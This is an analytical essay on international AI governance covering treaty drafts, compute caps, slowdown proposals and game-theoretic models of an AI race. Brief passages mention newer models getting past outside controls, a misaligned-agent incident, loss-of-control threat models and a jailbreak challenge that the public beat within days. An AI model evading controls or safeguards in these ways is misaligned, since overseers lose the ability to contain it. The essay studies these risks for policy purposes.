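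Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. They argue that a system can do great damage only if it has access to money, machines or networks, and that its owners can restrict that access, audit what the system does and build in automatic shut-offs. With such controls, a model does not have to be perfectly aligned, just as a bank does not need perfectly honest staff. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They want governments to invest in resilience so that society can absorb failures, and they oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because one failure there would do more damage.

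In September 2025 they published a guide to their argument, explaining that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and members of his group. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agreed that if AI able to do everything people can do arrived within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. Their main remaining disagreement is whether such AI will arrive that soon.

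The slow-adoption argument is weakest for AI companies' own use of AI. A company that uses its models to build the next ones doesn't need a regulator's approval or have to retrain customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, although full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Research also has bottlenecks, including computing time for experiments and the judgement to choose good ones. The research agent described earlier lacked that judgement. But the British tests weaken confidence in outside controls, because they suggest that newer models are better at getting past them. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to distrust anyone who names a date for the catastrophe, but their case for a very low R0 is weaker now than it was in 2025.

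### An open race or a national project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates each for four dangers. One of the dangers is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
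| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Under Off Switch and Halt, the treaty route, countries would build the means to stop dangerous AI development on demand and eventually use them to halt it, possibly for decades. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for that course. Their account of how each alternative could fail is more useful than the ratings.

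Light-Touch is close to the present situation. Companies race and governments mostly leave them alone, which brings economic benefits quickly and provokes nobody abroad. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible explanation of how this could last, and they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. In the meantime, companies would probably release very capable models openly, and terrorists could use them. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed funding defensive technologies to stay ahead of such attackers. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would work for biological weapons, which look much easier to make than to defend against.

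In a national project, the US government would take over the race, build advanced AI first and use it to control AI development everywhere. One well-guarded project can enforce safeguards and keep models away from terrorists. But according to Barnett and Scher, it must also stay ahead, prevent proliferation, avoid war, overcome limits in hardware or software, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and not become the instrument of a power grab at home. If each of these seven things had an independent 80% chance of going well, the chance of all of them going well would be about 21%. The chances are surely not independent, and some failures would be survivable, so the 21% only illustrates how quickly decent odds shrink when a plan needs several things to go well.

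### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals will not let any country win such a race. States that see another trying to dominate AI will fear for their survival and sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert tampering, then launch cyberattacks on data centres' power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the centres. If every state expects this, none will try to dominate AI. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists to some degree. To make it more stable, the paper suggests that governments build large data centres away from cities and state in advance how they would escalate.

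The idea requires no signed agreement and very little trust, but each side must be able to see what the other is doing and stop it. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists but weak enough for a rival state to get in. Frontier training is probably easy to detect and disrupt while it takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that may change. Automated research would make it even harder to choose when to strike, because a project could speed up inside existing data centres, with no new building for a satellite to photograph. Software improves gradually, without a trigger as unmistakable as the missile launch in nuclear deterrence. A state could therefore start a war over nothing by striking too early, or wait for proof until it is too late to act.

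### The September call for a slowdown

The companies proposed something milder in September. Coxon's resignation message had 172 million views within about a week, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do with greater abilities.

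He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense. The models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. With current models, he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want training to stop, and proposed three steps that need not happen strictly in order:

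- *Embedded evaluators.* Outside experts, such as METR's, get employee-like access to each frontier company, check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

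ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he ranked possible global deals by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast," much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

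Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry should pace the development of frontier AI, and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the essay an argument for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

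The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but not that the industry can police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that every part of the plan would benefit it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and enforces this with heavy fines. He argues that evaluators invited by a company will either depend on its money or earn a fraction of its salaries and end up applying for jobs there. METR's severe October review showed that an invited evaluator can be blunt, but METR had no power to make Anthropic act on its findings.

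Pledges between competing companies to hold back their products may also break competition law, which is why Amodei says that some forms of coordination need government support. Altman said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News. That holds for a company's own safety work but less so for a shared limit on the pace of development, since each company gains by exceeding the limit while the others comply. A pledge among American companies also does not bind Chinese ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of several well-resourced laboratories in several countries.

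### Domestic regulation

A law can prevent competitors from breaking ranks, at least within one country. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models be treated like aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He acknowledged that the most powerful systems might one day be more like nuclear material than aircraft and need stricter rules.

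By 30 November, Amodei also wanted to limit the speed of AI self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for US legislation that include such a limit. Under one version, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment.

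The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results from the group's model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
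| 14-day wait at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, because the company's research would continue meanwhile. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low and calls all the estimates highly uncertain. The estimates also make the generous assumption that the legal waiting period applies to every small improvement. Even so, the delays are short compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

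China limits how long the United States can slow down on its own. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage from the November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The United States could therefore slow down for roughly that long before a less careful rival caught up. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States needs an international deal. He would pause AI research now to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would resume slowly. Domestic law might be enough if safety needs one extra year, but five years would exceed any plausible American lead.

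### Export controls

Washington can try to lengthen America's lead by limiting China's access to compute. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. With less compute, Chinese developers would take longer to match each American advance. Amodei's November essay backs three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is generally critical of that essay but also supports the bills.

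Chips are only part of what a rival needs. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained in July that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Stealing a finished model would save a rival even more work. Chip controls also don't make American AI safer by themselves. They give companies more time, but companies may use it to develop AI faster.

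In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes so powerful that these no longer matter, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Export controls also make it harder to ask China for help with a slowdown. Beijing responded to the September essay with hostility within two days.

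### Amodei's December position

On 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should adopt a full pause alone, but that they should join "if there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He rated the chances of such a pause "very low", especially the chances of keeping it in place for long, and added "but we should try". *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the post at length.

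Six days earlier Amodei had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but a verified pause that included China would remove that concern. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, also apply to a global pause. The December post is therefore a step towards supporting a treaty, although it commits Anthropic to nothing unless governments act. His "very low" covers both the chance of getting an agreement and the chance that it holds, h. Only a low h could be a reason not to try.

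He thinks a global slowdown through a mixture of measures is more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies strictly. Export controls, action against distillation and better security at the laboratories would slow China enough to make this strict regulation feasible. China would also slow its own development a little, because the Communist Party sees AI as a political threat, as it once saw the country's technology industry. There would also be some negotiated restraint, such as incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses, according to International Business Times.

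The mixture is sturdier than the national project because no single part has to succeed completely. But its parts depend on each other, since strict regulation at home is workable only while the controls on China work. Most of it also does not exist yet. The speed limit is a proposal, and the evaluators are at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei himself warned in June that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

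A government comparing a treaty with the alternatives should therefore treat neither an open race nor the full mixture as certain. Suppose an open race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the full mixture would cut that to 6%, and there is a 50% chance of getting the full mixture. The risk without a treaty, R0, is then 8%. With c at 1% and the other figures from the earlier illustration, a treaty would be worth signing if its chance of holding were above 67%, compared with 44% if the only alternative were an open race.

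## What the draft agreements would limit, and how they would end

The danger a treaty would leave, RH, and its cost, c, depend on what it limits and for how long. The drafts so far come from researchers and campaigners, and range from a halt that could last decades to a simple cap on the electricity that new data centres may use.

### A ban with numbers attached

The most detailed draft is the halt agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It opens by banning parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, or permitting work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the parties would treat any unauthorised training above fixed limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

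The limits count the FLOP that go into training a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data, uses only listed techniques, and needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

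These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the maximum computation allowed. By 2025 developers had trained some 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a larger successor. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do than the computation used to train it, but they count FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They call their numbers guesses, and chose low ones because too high a limit could be fatal.

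A second limit applies to hardware. Within 120 days, each state would have to bring every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

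Under the two limits, a university laboratory could train small models without supervision, but a prohibited run on the same equipment would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

### Why a compute cap is not enough

The two years that 16 H100s would need for a 10²⁴ run are a safeguard only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after one year the same chips could match the run's result in eight months. After two years they would need less than three months, and after a little over four years about a week. Anyone with $500,000 could then legally, and without telling anybody, train a model of the kind the agreement was meant to prevent.

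Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress. Governments could keep lowering the limits to compensate, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong.

The draft agreements would also restrict research. One draft covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. Officials would class each line of work as controlled or banned, and states could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

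Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They cite as their American precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is compatible with free speech. Plan S, the AI Futures Project's version of a halt, assumes that a strict ban would make AI research as taboo as human cloning and slow progress at least tenfold. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the group's scenario, argues that enforcing such a ban would take massive surveillance, because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be much fuzzier than for cloning.

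Some people think a tight enough limit on computing power would make a research ban unnecessary. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario, one participant proposed letting algorithms improve while heavily restricting the supply of compute, and estimated that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Another estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, a cap would slow the discoveries that undermine it. The threefold trend comes from years in which researchers had growing computing power for their experiments, so it may well overstate progress under a cap. But neither participant offered measurements, and a new approach to AI might need far less computation. A compute cap alone would gain time, but estimates of how much differ by decades.

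The draft is also partly out of date. If the threefold trend has continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what took about four times as much in August 2025, which reduces the safety margin. More seriously, the draft mainly controls the training of new models rather than the use of existing ones, because the models of 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could automate a large part of that research, an agreement would have to control its use too, with more invasive measures. Now that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its AI development, a halt might need to go further than the 2025 text, which would raise c.

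### Who would run a halt, and what it would cost

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the Council would revise the limits and the list of restricted research. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change either one immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

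Neither government could therefore loosen the limits without the other's consent, which protects the halt if one of them changes its mind. But if training methods improve despite the research ban, the limits will have to keep falling, and either government could block that by withholding its consent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 states that decides most matters by majority. That would make deadlock rarer, but other states could outvote the United States and China even when the two agreed, which neither is likely to accept.

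The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect that it may have to last for decades. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short. They give no figure for the danger that would remain. Besides forgone technology, the most serious drawback they concede is that governments would centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and keep track of researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse all three powers. They argue that the present race is worse because it could leave the most powerful technology in history under the control of between one and ten people.

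On Bostrom's person-affecting view, a 20-year halt would mean a loss of about 16%. That is more than the whole danger in the 10% illustration, so signing would not be justified even if the treaty were certain to succeed. The loss, c, would be far smaller if later generations were also counted.

Scher and colleagues chose to give up some security so that people could keep using today's AI. Their draft would leave existing AI chips and the factories that make them in place, so a state that broke the agreement could move much faster than if the chips had been destroyed and the factories dismantled. Rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

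### Plan A: slower progress in public

The AI Futures Project proposes letting AI advance under a shared speed limit. In its scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the agreement would do this by slowing research, making AI laboratories more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

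The two governments limit how capable models may be and raise the limit together. Existing companies keep training and selling models, but in data centres that both sides can monitor. In the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as the best human experts, the governments stop raising the limit and put the models to work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten explains that the governments keep these models in sealed data centres in case they are misaligned.

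Meanwhile, the number of chips keeps growing under the scenario's cap on producing chips and robots, which allows fourfold growth every year. The scenario's limit for the United States in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, whereas MIRI's draft would require supervision of a cluster of 17 H100-equivalents.

The plans also take opposite positions on publishing research. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, although data centres that serve customers would stay private, according to 80,000 Hours. The AI Futures Project reasons that companies race for better algorithms because secret ones give them an advantage, so sharing each discovery with every competitor would remove much of the reason to race. It would also let outside scientists spot dangerous methods. Scher and colleagues would forbid publishing much of the same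 material.

A reader of the group's announcement objected that publishing discoveries is how AI has advanced so quickly, and that somebody will eventually publish an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The group replied that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that it was open to such limits if there were the political will for them. Another participant pointed out that secrecy between two governments is also risky, because both would know the efficient algorithm and each could run it without telling the other. Openness looks better as long as hidden projects have too little computing power to exploit what they read, but publication could be disastrous if a small cluster is enough.

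Plan A has no rule for settling disputes about what to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning on the job. American regulators consider this dangerous and Chinese regulators do not, so the presidents bargain and shout at each other until Xi agrees that both sides will ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that agreements exist to replace this kind of bargaining with procedures, and that states will hesitate to sign one without them. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that even a loose arrangement with full transparency would improve on the present. That may be true, but the lack of procedures makes RH hard to estimate, because the plan's safety depends on these decisions and nobody has said how they would be made.

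Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A is the nearest thing to a published figure for RH. The plan's advantage is a lower c. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, write that the economy would still roughly double every year. If AI at the level of top human experts cures major diseases in the 2030s, waiting until 2040 for superintelligence would lead to far fewer deaths than Bostrom's calculation implies. But Scott Alexander himself calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy", and it requires people to get honest work out of systems they do not yet trust.

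Leading AI companies would lose their technical advantage, and the United States would give up its lead. The public would lose some of its privacy, as well as access to new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the critique, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers under a firm promise not to store their queries, while services without that promise could use up to 100 billion. The group replied that the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on open models, in which case neither of the public's losses is necessary.

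### Two lighter proposals

A treaty could also allow development to continue until someone finds a danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that developers above a compute threshold submit to audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. If the auditors never found such a risk, the treaty would impose little on developers beyond the audits.

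Nobody can yet measure the risk reliably. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a test can alter a model's score significantly, and that the British institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The effect of a treaty therefore depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Auditors may rarely be able to stop a model if they must first prove that it is dangerous. Some of the proposals in the review instead require developers to prove that their models are safe, which could turn the treaty into a halt, because no developer can currently explain how its models reach their conclusions.

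Proposals also differ on which models need any attention. The compute thresholds in the review's survey of treaty proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and an executive order by President Biden used 10²⁶. One treaty proposal would have states revise its threshold at least once a year, while other researchers recommend revisions as often as every couple of months.

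The simplest idea is to limit construction. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from before Xi's visit to Washington, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Such sites are visible to satellites, and the post argues that self-improving AI will need a huge amount of new capacity. It concedes that a slowdown would probably make the stock market fall, but says a managed fall now would do less harm than a larger one later.

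A cap on new sites would not limit existing data centres, and companies could get more computation from each gigawatt by installing better chips. It would not slow improvements in algorithms either, except by leaving less computing power for experiments. Other countries could join and might receive permission to build more sites to serve their own populations. Unless the treaty also restricted who may use these sites, American and Chinese companies could rent them to get around the cap.

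### The proposals compared

| | What it limits | Who must join | What stays allowed | What people give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored chip clusters, research that advances general AI | The United States and China first, then nearly every state | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI | More capable AI, possibly for decades; some freedom of research; the US lead |
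| Plan A | The pace at which capabilities, chips and robots increase | The United States and China; others by invitation | New models up to a rising ceiling, and rapid economic growth | Company secrets, the US lead, new open-weight models, some privacy |
| Conditional treaty | Development above a compute threshold if audits find unacceptable risk | States with AI safety institutes or equivalents | Everything that passes the audits | Time and money for audits; projects that fail them |
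| Data-centre cap | Gigawatts of new data centres | The United States and China; others by invitation | All research, and all use of existing sites | Some growth in computing capacity; probably some stock-market wealth |

An agreement with smaller drawbacks can be harder to justify if it also reduces the danger less. Suppose the danger is 10% without a treaty and 13% after a failed one. A halt would lower it to 2% if it held, but its drawbacks would be as bad as 3 percentage points of added danger whether or not it held. The halt is worth signing if its chance of holding is above 55%. A data-centre cap with drawbacks equivalent to only 0.5 points would need a 70% chance, because it would lower the danger only to 8%. The cap may well have that better chance, since it requires less of everyone. It might also do less harm if it failed. If failure raised the danger only to 11%, the cap would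 need a 50% chance.

### Deciding when to relax the limits

Scher and colleagues would lift the halt when AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several possible signs, including a years-long record of solved alignment problems, an expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. These are sensible aims, but two rival governments could argue indefinitely about whether the world had met them.

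Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies this problem for a treaty that caps training compute. None of the earlier treaties in the paper's survey names a test that would end it because it had succeeded. Finke wants a test to be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the danger has really fallen, and verifiable, meaning that nobody can dispute whether it has been met. States would also want to keep some sovereignty, or freedom to decide for themselves. Finke grades the main options as follows:

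| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of years passes | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events lead a state to withdraw | Low | Low | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium |

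The conditions for ending an agreement that most accurately track the danger tend to be the hardest to verify. A five-year time limit is easy to verify, but it doesn't measure the danger, and companies that expect the limits to expire can spend the last year preparing to race. A council of safety experts could judge the danger directly. But if states asked it for the probability of extinction over the next 25 years, some would dispute the answer, and others might care more about unemployment.

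Narrower technical tests are easier to check, but a system might pass them without being safe. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None found a method that worked on all ten test cases, so the system would have passed a treaty condition of that kind. Its developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had beaten all ten. Companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording of any condition without serving its purpose, and people opposed to relaxing the limits might stage an incident to prevent it.

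Finke's solution is to impose the limits first and settle the conditions later. The treaty would run for five years while a new organisation worked out what would make further development safe. The organisation's conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

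The important difference between Finke's plan and the MIRI draft is what happens in a deadlock. Under Finke's plan the limits lapse unless the parties agree to keep them, so a government that wants to race only has to refuse, which could end the treaty while AI is still dangerous. Under the MIRI draft the limits stay until both powers agree to lift them, so one government could prolong a halt that had become unnecessary. Finke's plan should be easier to sign, since each government knows it can get out, but a government that fears extinction more than delay should prefer the MIRI draft.

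### Leaving early

Both proposals let a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a condition taken from Cold War arms control. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, while Finke's requires four.

Finke considers a country outside the treaty that was well behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and has begun building a data centre to house them. The notice period must be short enough to free members from the limit in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the quickest completion of any frontier data centre so far took about four. Finke uses the shorter figure as the notice period, which is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

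The calculation assumes that members cannot learn of chip deliveries to the outsider in advance or stop them. Good tracking of chip sales would give members more warning, so the notice period could be longer. It might need to be shorter if construction speeds up. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

The calculation also leaves out the case of a member that wants to race the others. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States gave notice and kept that lead, China would have four months to respond before the United States was free to resume development. Twelve months' notice would give China more time, and the MIRI draft also requires a departing state to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before leaving. A state that leaves to build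 superintelligence has strong reason to refuse, and Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to make barriers to withdrawal effective. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions.

The two notice periods reflect different plans for dealing with an outsider. Finke would let members drop the limits so they could develop AI faster than the outsider. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits and stop the outsider, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with force, because they expect whoever wins such a race to lose control of the resulting AI.

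## Why states would join, comply or cheat

The chance that an agreement holds, h, depends on what each government expects to gain by breaking it and on what it expects the other side to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to model how those expectations interact. The expected gain from cheating depends heavily on how dangerous each government believes AI to be.

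### Two games

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two countries that each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. One of them will build AI that can do most human mental work and get the larger prize. A country that races alone is more likely to win. But if either country races, both suffer a loss, which stands for accidents, misuse or war.

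Suppose the winner gets 10 points and the loser 2, and a country that races alone wins three times out of four. If the shared loss is 1 point, the average results are as follows, with the American score first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whatever China does, since it gets 7 instead of 6 if China holds back and 5 instead of 3 if China races. China is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back.

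Now suppose the shared loss is 4 points and everything else stays the same:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Racing against a country that holds back now earns 4 instead of 6, so a country does best to hold back if the other does. It should still race if the other races, because that earns 2 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can therefore each last once established.

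Racing alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the winner's prize, B is the loser's, and x is the chance that the country holding back wins. Here the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2 points. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 2 points and a stag hunt if it is above 2.

The two tables differ only in the size of the danger. Governments can act only on the danger they believe in, so the game they are playing depends on how large they believe it is. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the second game a trust dilemma. They argue that the usual reasons for racing, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states want to survive, imply this game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

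A stag hunt still requires considerable trust. In the second table, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. With a shared loss of 10 points, that threshold falls to 20%. Greater fear makes restraint easier, but in this model a government that is certain its rival is racing will race at any level of danger.

### Whether more danger means more restraint

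*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents a theory in which each country, once a race is under way, expects its rival to deploy dangerous AI regardless of what it does itself. Each country therefore faces the same catastrophe whether it races or waits, so the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. Tan concludes that the prospect of a worse catastrophe would not slow the race, and that smaller disasters along the way wouldn't either, because the winner would still take everything.

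Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different result. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company has moved beyond what safety research can handle. Of the two patterns they compare, racing and restraint, only racing is stable at low risk. Both are stable at moderate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk. They studied companies that maximise profit, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

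The two models differ on whether a country can reduce the danger by itself. In Tan's model it cannot, because its rival is about to deploy something just as dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sets the level of danger for everyone, so it gains some safety by slowing down even while its rival races to catch up. With a lead of several months, the United States is closer to the situation in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it would move towards the one in Tan's as China caught up.

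### Breakout, and leaders who disagree

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. He argued that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. Each would be tempted to break out, meaning to race for a decisive lead by cheating on the agreement or withdrawing from it. Each would also fear that the other was about to do the same, so any agreement would be extremely unstable. Nuclear deterrence differs because a country under nuclear attack can still fire back, while the loser of an AI race might be unable to retaliate.

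*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that nobody can control a superintelligence, so a country that breaks the ban to build one gains nothing and dies with everyone else. Even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders do not want to be destroyed. A government that understood superintelligence would have no more reason to build one than North Korea has to use those weapons.

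*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post, shows when a state would gain by building superintelligence after its rival has paused. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of a catastrophe, and q the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Building is then worth (1 − q)W − qD. A mutual pause is worth zero, so building is better only if q is below W/(W + D). A leader who thinks the harm of a catastrophe is nine times the value of winning should therefore prefer a mutual pause once q exceeds 10%. If the leader thinks the two are equal, the threshold is 50%.

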